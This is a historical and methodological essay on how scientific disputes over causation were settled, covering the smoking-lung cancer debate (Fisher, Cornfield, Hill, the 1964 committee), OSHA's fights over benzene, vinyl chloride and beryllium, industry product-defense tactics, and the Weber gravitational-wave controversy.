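
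This was a fair point about the causal theory, though Fisher made too much of the numbers. The difference between 61.6 and 67.2 percent was barely significant, and it disappeared when Doll and Hill compared the lung cancer patients with all their other patients and allowed for age and sex. *Lung cancer and smoking* (1958), a reader's letter to The Spectator, pointed out that inhaling seemed to make no difference in a later Doll and Hill study of 1,400 patients, published in 1952. The lack of an effect was still puzzling, but much less so than a protective effect. Smokers may also have misjudged whether they inhaled, which would hide a real difference. Larger cohort studies later found that smokers' overall death rates did vary with how much they inhaled.

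Fisher was a paid consultant to the British tobacco manufacturers. In their 1963 Royal Society memoir of him, the statisticians Frank Yates and Kenneth Mather acknowledged this work but attributed his interest to a dislike of puritanism and perhaps his own enjoyment of tobacco. *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) reports that the historian Robert Proctor suspects Fisher was naive rather than deceitful. That seems more likely, though it is hard to be sure of his motives.

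The payment is a good reason to check which evidence Fisher left out, and he used the inhaling figures selectively. But whether a gene causes both smoking and cancer does not depend on who paid the person who suggested it. Fisher named a particular confounder and proposed a way to look for it, which the Frank Statement did not, but he did not work out how strong the confounder would have to be to explain the association.

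### Cornfield's inequality

The statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues did so in 1959. Suppose that smoking has no effect, and that some trait raises the risk of lung cancer. A share *p* of smokers have the trait, and a smaller share *q* of nonsmokers. People with the trait get the disease at rate *a*, and people without it at a lower rate *b*. Each group's overall rate is a weighted average of the two, so a study would observe a relative risk of

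*R* = [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*] / [*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*].

Now multiply the bottom of this fraction by *p*, multiply the top by *q*, and subtract the second result from the first. The terms containing *a* cancel, leaving *b*(*p* − *q*). Since *p* is larger than *q*, this cannot be negative, and it follows that

*p* / *q* ≥ *R*.

The trait must therefore be at least 9 times as common in smokers as in nonsmokers to produce a relative risk of 9. If 10 percent of nonsmokers have it, at least 90 percent of smokers must have it. If 15 percent of nonsmokers have it, at least 135 percent of smokers would have to, which is impossible.

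These minimums understate what the skeptic's explanation requires, because they suffice only if nobody without the trait ever gets lung cancer. Suppose that 5 percent of nonsmokers and 60 percent of smokers carry the trait, which makes it 12 times as common in smokers. The trait would then have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by about 54 to produce a relative risk of 9. A weaker trait would leave part of the difference for smoking to explain.

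The inequality also shows why the ratio mattered more than the number of extra deaths in the argument with Berkson. Only a strong confounder could account for a large ratio, however rare the disease. But a twofold risk, which diet or lack of exercise might plausibly explain, can produce a large number of extra heart deaths.

In a passage quoted in *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021), Cornfield and colleagues concluded that a hypothetical agent would have to be as strongly associated with lung cancer as cigarettes were, and that "no such agent has been found or suggested." This was a little unfair to Fisher, who had suggested a gene, though he had given no reason to think its association was nearly strong enough. He was right that such genes exist, since geneticists have found variants on chromosome 15 that are associated with both heavier smoking and lung cancer. Each copy raises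 the odds of lung cancer by roughly a third.

### The E-value

Cornfield's condition sets a minimum for the confounder's association with smoking. The confounder must also multiply the risk of disease by at least *R*. Meeting both minimums may not be enough to explain the whole association. If a confounder is up to *x* times as common among exposed people and multiplies the risk of disease by up to *y*, it can produce a relative risk of at most *xy* / (*x* + *y* − 1) by itself.

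*Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) applies this bound to Hammond and Horn's data, using a relative risk of 10.73. A confounder with both *x* and *y* equal to 10.73 would only just meet Cornfield's two conditions. If its largest possible effect were removed, smokers would still have 1.91 times the risk of nonsmokers (95 percent confidence interval 1.42 to 2.55).

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and the statistician Peng Ding turned the bound into a single number in 2017. Their E-value is the smallest strength that both links must have, if they are equally strong, for a confounder to explain an association away. Setting *x* and *y* equal to *E* and the bound equal to *R* gives a quadratic equation, and its larger solution is the formula that *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) gives:

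*E* = *R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1)).

For a relative risk of 9, the E-value is about 17.5. For the invented solvent workers, whose relative risk was 1.5, it is about 2.4, and many ordinary habits and circumstances might have links that strong. Cornfield's argument is therefore very effective against attempts to explain away the lung cancer finding, but much less effective when the increase in risk is small.

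*A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) points out that the inequality and the E-value show the minimum strength a hidden factor would need to explain the association, but not how probable it is that one exists. Neither addresses selection or measurement errors, so both answer Fisher's genetic hypothesis better than Berkson's doubts about sampling.

### The gene and the calendar

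According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, scientists rejected Fisher's genetic hypothesis in the 1950s mainly because of trends over time. Lung cancer had become far more common within a few decades, and a population's genes cannot change that quickly. Among white American men, the age-adjusted death rate rose from 3.8 per 100,000 in 1930 to 31.0 in 1956. The closest feasible substitute for an experiment was a study of identical twins who differed in smoking. Such a study did find more lung cancer in the twins who smoked, but it did not appear until 1996.

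The trend does not refute every version of the hypothesis, since a new pollutant might have harmed mainly people whose genes also disposed them to smoke. But that explanation requires a second hidden cause, and the obvious candidate, city air, did not fit the evidence well, because Hammond found an extremely strong association between cigarettes and lung cancer in rural areas as well as large cities.

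People who stopped smoking were a further problem for Fisher's genetic explanation, since quitting does not change anyone's genes. A defender could answer that people who manage to quit differ genetically from those who cannot, but that answer is weaker when a whole group changes its behavior. So many British doctors gave up cigarettes that lung cancer became relatively less common among them as the study went on, while other cancers did not. This evidence came after official bodies had reached their verdicts.

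### The committee of 1964

By 1962, several expert groups had accepted that smoking caused lung cancer. American health organizations and two national institutes had set up a study group, which in 1957 called the evidence "beyond reasonable doubt." Britain's Medical Research Council reached a similar conclusion that year. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians in London concluded that cigarettes caused both lung cancer and bronchitis, and urged the government to take seven steps to reduce smoking. The Atlantic Monthly reported this to American readers.

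Burney's successor, Luther Terry, wanted a verdict the industry would find hard to dismiss. In July 1962 he met representatives of government agencies, medical and health organizations, and the Tobacco Institute, who drew up a list of more than 150 possible members for an advisory committee. Any of the organizations, including the Tobacco Institute, could strike out a name without giving a reason. Terry's office also excluded anyone who had taken a public position on smoking and health. From the remaining names, it chose ten scientists and physicians, several of whom smoked.

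These rules kept out many of the people who knew the research best, and they might have produced a timid committee by letting the industry remove its likely critics. But they also make the verdict more persuasive, because the companies could hardly complain that their opponents had packed the panel.

The committee held that statistics alone could not prove causation and that the decision required judgment. It judged each association by five criteria:

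- **Consistency:** whether different studies and methods found it.
- **Strength:** how large the relative risk was.
- **Specificity:** how closely the exposure and the particular disease went together.
- **Temporal relationship:** whether the exposure came first.
- **Coherence:** whether a causal explanation fit the other known facts about the disease.

*Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives a summary odds ratio for lung cancer of 5.43 for 25 case-control studies and a summary mortality ratio of 10.8 for seven cohorts. The case-control results ranged from 0.8 to 35.4, but all except two of the studies found a statistically significant increase. The cohort ratios ranged from 4.9 to 20.2.

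The committee set aside two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no excess deaths among the company's workers. The studies had compared employees with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and had not recorded whether each employee smoked. Studies with these faults could miss a large effect, and the same faults would have been a reason to distrust them if they had found one.

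On January 11, 1964, the committee reported that cigarette smoking was a cause of lung cancer in men. Smokers also died more often of coronary disease, but the committee did not consider a causal link established. It accepted, as Berkson had rightly argued, that a higher death rate among smokers was not enough by itself to show causation.

### Hill's nine viewpoints

A year later Hill gave the Royal Society of Medicine his own account of how to decide whether an association is causal. He described nine "viewpoints" and gave examples of how most of them could mislead.

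| Viewpoint | What to ask | Hill's example or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much higher is the rate in exposed people? | Few carriers of the meningitis bacterium get meningitis, yet it is the cause |
| Consistency | Have others found it in other places and by other methods? | Repeating a flawed design repeats the flaw |
| Specificity | Is it limited to certain people and diseases? | Contaminated milk spread many different diseases |
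| Temporality | Which came first? | Early disease may change what people eat |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more disease? | Exposure is often hard to measure |
| Plausibility | Does a mechanism make sense? | A 19th-century essayist ridiculed the idea that vermin spread typhus |
| Coherence | Does it fit what is known about the disease? | Arsenic causes skin cancer in people, but researchers had not reproduced it in animals |
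| Experiment | Does removing the exposure reduce the disease? | Such evidence is available only occasionally |
| Analogy | Has something similar caused similar harm? | It is fair only in some circumstances |

Hill refused to turn these nine viewpoints into "hard-and-fast rules of evidence." He said that none of them could prove or disprove causation and that none was indispensable. He wanted investigators to use them to judge whether any other explanation fit the facts as well as cause and effect did. Temporality comes closest to being a requirement, because a cause cannot follow its effect. The other eight can all be absent even when an exposure is harmful.

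Hill's best example came from a nickel refinery in South Wales. Between 1929 and 1938, sixteen of about a thousand workers and pensioners died of lung cancer, when national rates predicted one. Eleven more died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when the rates predicted a fraction of a death. Hill knew of no similar study. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, and until recently animal experiments had not supported the link. The case would have failed a checklist's tests of consistency and plausibility, but Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to call it proof of a grave hazard.

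He was equally wary of significance tests, which he thought could show what chance might do but contributed nothing further to proof. His earlier study of cotton workers had 36 tables and no significance tests, because the differences were so large. He also thought the amount of evidence needed should depend on the action it was meant to justify. Slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, but making people give up cigarettes would require very strong evidence. This is close to Rudner's argument about inductive risk.

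Teachers and writers turned Hill's viewpoints into a checklist anyway. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* notes that the usual version has no method for deciding whether a study satisfies each item or for combining the results. Anyone resisting regulation can use such a list to look for gaps in the evidence on nine separate points. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* (2006) describes a related misuse, in which people invoke "causality" to dismiss findings about hazards, although Hill never meant his viewpoints to rule out a cause.

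### Closed in science, open in public

Several kinds of evidence together, rather than any single study, ended the scientific dispute. Case-control and cohort studies had different weaknesses, but both linked smoking to lung cancer. The risk rose with the number of cigarettes smoked and fell after people quit. Tar caused tumors in animals, and pathologists found abnormal cells in smokers' airways. Cornfield calculated how extreme a confounding factor would have to be to account for the link. Each piece of evidence had gaps, but by the early 1960s a skeptic needed a different objection to nearly every piece. Scholars have since tried to date the consensus from citation patterns, but judging by the official verdicts, scientists reached it roughly between 1957 and 1964.

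The dispute therefore ended in resolution, and the 1964 committee mattered less for its authority than for giving officials an announcement they could act on. If its authority had closed the question, it would be hard to explain the earlier British and American verdicts, which other people had reached under other rules.

The controversy closed although some scientists still disagreed. Fisher died in 1962 without changing his mind, and the Leeds scientist Philip Burch was still disputing the link in the 1970s. Burch drew attention to evidence on inhaling, though he conceded in a letter about his book *The Biology of Cancer* that it could not provide "definitive tests of all causal hypotheses."

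The industry's campaign only partly explains why the public heard a different account. Kinlen (2005) reports in *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* that about 80 percent of British men smoked in 1950, and few of them probably welcomed evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. Many doctors also distrusted statistical evidence. *Medicine and the Public* recounts that earlier British work on the link had carried little weight because it relied on correlations, which people did not yet regard as a legitimate explanation.

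Disagreement among eminent statisticians was therefore useful to the companies, apart from its scientific merit. In *A Brief Review* (1960), Clarence Little of the industry's research committee cited the "unresolved conflicts of opinion which exist among statisticians themselves." Such conflicts did exist, but a reader could not tell from that phrase how many statisticians were on each side or whether anyone had answered the objections.

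Fisher's arguments also spread without help from the companies. In June 1959 a columnist in The Spectator recommended his pamphlet on smoking to anyone who thought the case proven, and reasonably asked why lung cancer was rising more slowly in women when smoking was rising faster among them. Peto (1976), reviewing *The Biology of Cancer*, gave the answer that most researchers accepted. Lung cancer incidence rises with roughly the fourth or fifth power of the time since a person started smoking, so someone who has smoked for 40 years has at least 16 times the risk of someone who has smoked as heavily for 20. Most British women had taken up cigarettes about 30 years after men, so in 1959 most of their lung cancer was still to come.

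## Workplace chemicals and the demand for proof, 1969 to 2017

In 1969 the American National Standards Institute, a private body, adopted a voluntary limit of 10 parts per million (ppm) for benzene in workplace air. Benzene is a solvent and a component of gasoline, and high doses damage the blood. Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, and the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could at first adopt existing limits without a hearing. In 1971 it adopted about 425 of them, including the benzene limit, which became federal law.

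Changing a limit was much harder. OSHA had to publish a proposal, take comments and usually hold a hearing. Opponents could then sue, and a federal appeals court would decide whether "substantial evidence" supported the new rule. The Surgeon General had no power to restrict leaded gasoline in 1925, so no one needed to challenge him in court. Once OSHA could impose limits, companies had good reason to build a scientific record for a lawsuit.

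*Manufacturing Uncertainty* (Michaels and Monforton, 2005) reports that employers often told OSHA they had seen no extra disease among their own workers, but had rarely done a study capable of detecting it. In 1973 the makers of dichlorobenzidine, a chemical used in dyes, said that "not a single case" of cancer could be attributed to it, although it caused cancer in animals. One of them, Upjohn, had switched to it from benzidine, a known cause of bladder cancer, only in the mid-1960s, so too little time had passed for cancers to appear. A 1995 study found an eightfold excess of bladder cancer among workers who had started at Upjohn's plant after the switch.

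### Vinyl chloride

In early 1974 a physician at B.F. Goodrich reported four cases of angiosarcoma of the liver at a factory in Louisville, Kentucky, that handled vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic. The cancer is so rare that four cases in one factory caused alarm, and investigators soon found dozens more at other plants. Manufacturers had concealed from regulators that laboratory animals were developing the same cancer at doses below OSHA's limit.

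OSHA proposed to allow no detectable vinyl chloride. The plastics industry's trade association hired Hill and Knowlton, the public relations firm behind the cigarette companies' campaign. The firm advised the association to promote a looser limit and say that nobody had demonstrated a hazard at that level, though it noted in its internal papers that nobody had demonstrated the level to be safe either.

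The industry sued over OSHA's final standard and lost in 1975, about a year after the first report. The appeals court wrote that "the factual finger points, it does not conclude," and that the agency had to protect workers even where research was deficient.

The disease itself explains why the industry lost so quickly better than its tactics do, since it used much the same argument as the cigarette makers. Angiosarcoma is so rare that a confounder would have had to multiply the risk enormously to produce four cases in one factory, whereas four cases of a common cancer might have been a coincidence, and smoking might have accounted for a modest excess. The animal results also made it hard to argue that only the heavy exposures of the past had been dangerous.

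### The benzene decision

By 1977 several studies had linked heavy benzene exposure to leukemia. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) reported a leukemia rate at least five times the expected rate among workers at two Ohio plants. In February 1978 OSHA issued a standard that cut the exposure limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm.

OSHA had little direct evidence that benzene caused leukemia at 10 ppm. A NIOSH report on plants in Ohio had wrongly suggested that the air there generally contained no more than 15 ppm, and OSHA later acknowledged that the study did not show leukemia below 25 ppm. A Dow Chemical study found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 were expected, and those three had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm. But Dow's researchers thought the men had probably worked with other carcinogens too. OSHA relied instead on its general policy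 of presuming that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone proved otherwise, and setting the limit as low as was feasible for industry.

OSHA estimated that the standard would require about $266 million in equipment and reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers. The initial cost per worker ranged from $1,390 in rubber manufacturing to $82,000 in the refineries that produced benzene.

On July 2, 1980, the Supreme Court struck the standard down by five votes to four. Justice Stevens (1980) held in the main opinion in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* that OSHA must first find a "significant risk" at the existing limit. The agency had to show that such a risk was more likely than not, and could not leave industry to prove safety. For example, Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant,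 but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from gasoline vapors significant.

Stevens wrote that OSHA did not need "anything approaching scientific certainty" to meet this test, and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years. If the same people worked for 45 years, the period OSHA uses for a working life, that would come to 15 deaths, or one in 2,000. Many of these workers breathed far less than the 10 ppm limit, so the risk at the limit would have been higher. OSHA could have argued that this risk was significant, and it lost partly because it instead rejected the estimate and offered none of its own.

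OSHA restored the 1 ppm limit for benzene in 1987. *Benzene and leukemia* (1987) reported 3.37 times as many leukemia deaths as expected among exposed workers (95 percent confidence interval 1.54 to 6.41). It also estimated each worker's exposure, which OSHA had been unable to do from earlier studies.

*Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimated that benzene exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 leukemia deaths. The range is wide because the estimate draws on three studies that implied different risks. The calculation assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose, which resembles the assumption that OSHA had failed to defend in court. It also includes about 370 workers who breathed more than 10 ppm, which the old limit already prohibited. The delay probably caused deaths, but the Court's ruling did not cause all of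 the deaths in the estimate.

Since 1980, OSHA has often used a risk of one in a thousand as a guide to what is significant, and courts have generally upheld its findings of significant risk, according to OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Beryllium* (2017). In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency may not set health limits by weighing costs against benefits, because Congress had put workers' health first wherever protection was feasible. A company could therefore argue that a risk was insignificant or a limit infeasible, but not that a limit cost too much for the good it did. This gave companies another reason to present objections about cost as objections about science.

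### Judges and expert witnesses

In 1993 the Supreme Court gave judges a further role in scientific disputes when it ruled, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, that federal judges must decide whether an expert's testimony is relevant and reliable before a jury may hear it. The aim is reasonable, since jurors may struggle to recognize a bad study. Michaels and Monforton object that the rule encourages defendants to attack each piece of evidence separately, whereas scientists usually weigh all the evidence together.

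Their example is Parlodel, a drug that stopped women from producing milk after childbirth. Some young women had heart attacks or strokes soon after taking it. The FDA relied on case reports, animal studies and the drug's effect on blood pressure when it asked for warnings in 1985 and when it asked the manufacturer in 1994 to stop selling the drug for this use. Several judges nevertheless refused to let juries hear experts who relied on the same kinds of evidence.

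The FDA and the courts were answering different questions, and an agency may need less evidence to withdraw a drug that healthy women can do without than a court needs to hold a company liable for one woman's stroke. Still, civil plaintiffs ordinarily have to show only that their claim is more likely than not to be true, and Michaels and Monforton argue that the judges demanded a certainty nobody could have provided. The project that supported their work received major funding from a trust set up in litigation over silicone breast implants.

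The US Chamber of Commerce wanted agencies to apply the *Daubert* standards to the evidence behind regulations as well. Its proposal was part of a wider campaign for "sound science."

### Beryllium and the taxicab limit

Beryllium is a light, strong metal that increases the yield of nuclear weapons. Breathing small amounts of its dust can cause chronic beryllium disease, a sometimes fatal lung disease that develops only in people whose immune systems have become sensitized to the metal.

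In the back seat of a taxi in 1948, Merril Eisenbud, an industrial hygienist at the Atomic Energy Commission, and Willard Machle, a consulting physician, chose a limit for beryllium of 2 micrograms per cubic meter of air. Eisenbud later wrote that they had no epidemiological basis for it. The commission adopted the limit in 1949, and new cases of beryllium disease fell dramatically. But some workers hired afterward fell ill at exposures that appeared to be below the limit. So did people who had washed workers' clothes, and someone who had driven a milk truck near a beryllium plant. OSHA adopted the limit in 1971 and proposed to halve it in 1975, after animal studies linked beryllium to cancer, but never finished that rule.

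Brush Wellman, the leading American producer of beryllium, later told the Energy Department that it was "unaware of any scientific evidence that the standard is not protective." It knew of reports of disease below the exposure limit but considered all of them unsound. Michaels quotes the company's 1991 instructions to managers on how to answer if anyone asked whether the limit was reliable. They were to say that in most cases the company could point to an exposure above the limit, usually accidental, and that where it could not, "we also cannot say that there was not excessive exposure."

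On this reasoning, no case of disease could count against the limit. Many people who spend years in a beryllium plant, including those who stay healthy, will at some point breathe more than 2 micrograms, so finding such an episode in a sick worker's past proves little. A better test is to compare how often people fall ill at different exposure levels.

OSHA describes a study by Schuler and colleagues at a plant that processed copper-beryllium alloy. Ninety-nine percent of the full-shift air samples from workers' breathing zones were below the limit, and the median was one hundredth of it. Yet six of the 152 workers who took part had chronic beryllium disease. None of the 26 office workers, who had the lowest exposures, was ill or even sensitized. Half of the affected workers remembered a high-exposure incident, so Brush Wellman may have been right that brief peaks mattered. But if such incidents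 happened in a plant that was nearly always below the limit, the limit was not protecting its workers.

In September 1999 Brush Wellman sponsored a scientific conference on beryllium, a few months before the Energy Department was due to issue a new rule. Scientists from Exponent, the industry's product defense firm, told the conference that choosing a single new limit was difficult. They called for more research on particle size, different beryllium compounds and skin contact, and suggested that a series of limits might need consideration in three or four years.

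The role of skin contact turned out to be an important question. After a beryllium ceramics plant introduced respirators, skin protection and better housekeeping, sensitization fell from about 5.6 cases per 1,000 person-months to between 0.7 and 2.7, although the amount of beryllium in the air hardly changed. This was a good reason to require skin protection, as OSHA later did, but it did not justify leaving the dust limit unchanged.

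The Energy Department issued its rule that December. It kept the legal limit at 2 micrograms but added an "action level" of 0.2, at which employers had to begin taking precautions. Michaels, then the department's chief safety officer for nuclear weapons plants, writes loosely that the rule reduced the acceptable exposure tenfold.

### How a lung cancer excess stopped being significant

Beryllium may also cause lung cancer. In 1992 Ward and colleagues reported on 9,225 men who had worked at seven beryllium plants. Lung cancer had killed 280 of them, compared with 221.5 expected from national rates, a ratio of 1.26. The 95 percent confidence interval was about 1.12 to 1.42, so the excess was statistically significant.

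In 2002 Levy and colleagues published a reanalysis. They adjusted for smoking in different ways and compared workers at two plants with people in nearby cities rather than the whole country. The overall excess was not significant in eight of their nine approaches. Michaels calls the reanalysis "alchemy" and notes that the firm behind it had worked extensively for the tobacco industry.

His account omits that Ward and colleagues had also adjusted for smoking, using information on about 16 percent of the men. This lowered the ratio to 1.12, which was not significant either, so the doubt about smoking predated the reanalysis. The International Agency for Research on Cancer still excluded the reanalysis from a later review because of its methodological limitations, and classified beryllium as a human carcinogen.

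A small increase in the expected number of deaths was enough to make the excess statistically insignificant. With 280 observed deaths, the threshold is about 248 expected deaths, only 12 percent above the original figure, and a different assumption about smoking can raise the expected number that much.

Dividing the data can have the same effect. Suppose someone splits the cohort into four equal groups, each with 70 deaths where 55.4 were expected.

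| | Deaths | Expected | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cohort | 280 | 221.5 | 1.26 | 1.12 to 1.42 |
| Each quarter | 70 | 55.4 | 1.26 | 0.99 to 1.60 |

The ratio has not changed, but none of the four groups now has a significant excess.

It is harder to create statistical significance by reanalyzing data than to remove it. Michaels (2020), in *Science for Sale*, explains that if an exposure has no effect, the data contain no excess disease for a new analysis to find, so it will generally not find any. Common weaknesses in workplace studies also tend to hide real effects. For example, half of the men in the beryllium cohort had worked at the plants for less than a year, and including many lightly exposed people usually makes an excess of disease look smaller.

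Michaels overstates how much easier it is to remove statistical significance than to create it, though. Someone who tests 40 diseases or subgroups when there is no effect should expect about two significant results by chance, and can publish only those. Removing significance is easier when a study is judged on the overall result of one planned comparison, but much less so when the analyst can choose among many.

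Government scientists also reanalyze data. *Exposure to beryllium and occurrence of lung cancer* (Levy, Roth and Deubner, 2007) reexamined a NIOSH study that had compared workers who died of lung cancer with other workers. The same year, *Adjustment for temporal confounders in a reanalysis of a case–control study* (Schubauer-Berigan, Deddens and colleagues, 2007), by a team that included the NIOSH study's lead author, reanalyzed the data to look for confounding.

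### The rule of 2017

In 2001 the new Bush administration dropped the stronger beryllium rule from OSHA's agenda, and in 2002 the agency asked for more information on some of the questions Exponent had raised. Work resumed slowly, and in 2010 five independent scientists reviewed OSHA's draft risk assessment and supported its main conclusions. In 2012 Brush Wellman's parent company, by then called Materion, and the United Steelworkers union jointly proposed a standard that largely matched the one OSHA proposed three years later.

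OSHA, which Michaels had led under President Obama, issued the final rule in January 2017. The rule cut the legal limit to 0.2 micrograms, matching the Energy Department's 1999 action level. In *US Department of Labor issues final rule to lower beryllium levels* (2017), OSHA said the rule would protect 62,000 workers. The agency expected it to prevent 90 deaths a year at an annual cost of $73.9 million. Of those deaths, 86 were from chronic beryllium disease and only four were from lung cancer, so the case for the rule would have been almost as strong even if the critics were entirely right about lung cancer.

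OSHA first proposed a lower beryllium limit in 1975, the year the vinyl chloride standard survived in court, but did not adopt one until 2017. Both substances cause an unusual disease, so rarity alone cannot explain why beryllium took longer. One likely reason is that the beryllium dispute was about how much exposure was harmful. The industry accepted that beryllium made people ill, but could blame each case on some unrecorded accident. Most exposed workers also stayed healthy, because only some people become sensitized. The change of administration in 2001 added years to the delay, and after 1980 OSHA had to demonstrate a significant risk, a requirement that did not apply to vinyl chloride. It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to the industry's arguments.

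### What product defense firms do

Product defense firms employ toxicologists, epidemiologists and statisticians who review the literature, estimate risks and reanalyze other people's studies, often for publication in peer-reviewed journals. The Weinberg Group used to advertise on its website that it had assessed the "methodological flaws" of the study linking the decongestant phenylpropanolamine to stroke and had led its client's dispute with the FDA.

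The manufacturers and the FDA had agreed on that study's design before anyone knew the result, so neither side could pick a method to suit the result. The manufacturers still contested the finding for nearly a year. They were entitled to check the work, because researchers can carry out a good design badly, but they were in a weak position to complain about features of the design that they had already accepted.

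Another technique is to argue that workers in a study breathed more of a chemical than the researchers estimated. This makes the chemical look safer, because the same illnesses are then linked to a higher dose. Michaels calls such revisions "farcical," but in the benzene case NIOSH had in fact understated exposures in the Ohio plants. He concedes that product defense studies are not always wrong. Baur, Soskolne and Bero (2019), in *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained*, say that industry funding does not by itself undermine a study's integrity, though they consider the risk of bias high. Other researchers have tried to measure how funding affects results, for instance in studies of the plastics chemical bisphenol A.

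Michaels and Monforton recommend that regulators give reanalyses less weight than original studies, and that anyone submitting research disclose whether the investigators could publish without the sponsor's consent. Disclosure is the better proposal, because automatically giving reanalyses less weight would also affect NIOSH's reanalysis of its own beryllium data and any reanalysis that corrected a real mistake.

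Companies can also reply that costly rules deserve close scrutiny. Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed in the benzene case, writing that "perfect safety is a chimera." Stevens pointed out that workplaces contain thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, and that an agency that spends time on a trivial one has less for a serious one. Michaels and Monforton themselves warn that environmental activists can misuse uncertainty by demanding certainty that a policy will do no harm.

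This is a sound argument for checking the evidence, and in the benzene case checking revealed a real gap. It is a much weaker defense of Brush Wellman, because its managers' explanation would have fit any number of sick workers. The benzene industry's witness, by contrast, gave an estimate of deaths that OSHA could test and dispute.

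## How scholars explained the end of controversies, 1975 to 1995

Brush Wellman's managers could explain away any worker's illness by assuming an exposure that nobody had recorded. In the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins found physicists stuck in similar circular reasoning, in a dispute where no company had a product to protect. His account started a long argument about whether evidence or something else ends scientific controversies.

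### Weber's bars

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that come from violent events such as collisions between dense stars. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland tried to detect them with large aluminum bars. A passing wave should make the bars vibrate, and crystals converted the vibration into an electrical signal. In 1969 he announced that he was detecting waves. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's teaching notes on Collins's work, gives the rate as about seven signals a day. Franklin's *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2010) puts it at a thousand times what Einstein's theory implied.

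Heat and stray disturbances also shake a bar, so Weber used two bars far apart and looked for moments when both signals jumped together. Some jumps coincide by chance. To estimate how many, he compared one bar's record with a delayed copy of the other's. A real wave reaches both bars at almost the same moment, so it adds coincidences only when there is no delay. Weber reported such a surplus. Six other groups ran their own experiments, and none found any waves.

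Six failures to replicate a result may not refute it. Collins (1975) pointed out in *The Seven Sexes* that a physicist who finds nothing may have done the experiment badly. Experimenting is a skill, and the only direct sign that someone has exercised it properly is that the experiment gives the right result. Collins later called this difficulty the experimenter's regress. To learn whether detectable waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector, meaning one that gives the right result, but the right result depends on whether detectable waves reach the Earth.

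The regress does not arise in most experiments. Collins also studied a physicist who struggled to build a new kind of gas laser, even though he had experience with such lasers and knew the experts. Everyone agreed on what counted as success, because a working laser of that type could vaporize concrete. Weber and his critics had no such test. In Collins's view, they were negotiating what would count as repeating the experiment rather than repeating it.

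### How the dispute ended

Weber found fault with all six of the other experiments, and his critics found fault with five of them. When Collins asked physicists whose results they trusted, they gave some reasons that had little to do with the apparatus, including an experimenter's personality, the prestige of his university, whether he worked in industry, and his nationality.

Most critics had published cautiously, since finding no gravitational waves might mean only that they lacked the skill to find them. Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, credits the physicist Richard Garwin with the first unambiguous published statements against Weber. Others then became just as firm. A member of the group that led the attack told Collins that an ordinary report of finding nothing "would have just sunk without trace." By about 1975 nearly every physicist except Weber and his supporters considered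 the matter closed.

Allan Franklin, a physicist who turned to the history and philosophy of experiments, thinks the evidence closed the controversy. The critics had exchanged data and computer programs and confirmed one another's results. They had fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and picked them up, whereas Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses. Weber preferred his method because he thought real waves might last longer than the critics expected. The critics therefore ran his method on their own data, and one group searched specifically for longer pulses, but they still found nothing.

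Weber had also made errors. He admitted that a programming mistake had created false coincidences, and he reported coincidences between two detectors whose data turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. Critics suspected him of adjusting the threshold for a signal until the surplus of coincidences looked best. Garwin and a colleague showed in a computer simulation that this could produce a surplus from pure noise.

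Collins answers that an electrostatic pulse might not be a fair substitute for a gravitational wave in the calibration, because the pulse pushes on one end of a bar while a wave would act on all of it. In *Changing Order* (1985), he argues that Weber could have defended himself for longer by refusing to accept the test. Franklin concedes that this case is unusual. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he writes that the substitute signal is plainly adequate in most experiments, and that physicists work hard to establish this where it is doubtful.

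Collins and Franklin disagreed less than their heated exchange suggests. Collins denies that he ever said the critics were irrational or that replication was impossible. Franklin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, agrees that physicists applied no formal rule, but says they made "a reasoned judgment." They still differ over what ended the controversy, and Franklin has the better case. As Feiten observes, physicists' use of nonscientific criteria does not show that they lacked scientific ones. Weber was also forceful and had a reputation as a pioneer, yet his certainty did not end the controversy. Garwin's bluntness probably affected when physicists spoke up more than what they concluded. The gravitational waves that the LIGO observatories first detected in 2015 were far too weak for Weber's bars to have registered.

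The regress explains why a single study of a hazard rarely ends an argument. A critic can cite the results themselves as proof that a study that found harm was flawed and one that found none was well done. Avoiding this requires judging a study by features that do not depend on its result, as the Surgeon General's committee did with the American Tobacco studies in 1964.

### Kinds of ending

In 1987 the philosophers H. Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan published *Scientific Controversies*, a collection on how disputes end. One contributor was Ernan McMullin, who had resisted Rudner's argument about values in science. He distinguished three endings:

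- **Resolution.** The participants come to agree on the merits of the case, by standards of evidence they accept. Smoking and lung cancer is an example.
- **Closure.** Something other than evidence stops the argument, such as the authority of a state. In 1948 Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's backing, suppressed genetics in the Soviet Union.
- **Abandonment.** The participants lose interest, move on to other work or die before anyone has settled the question.

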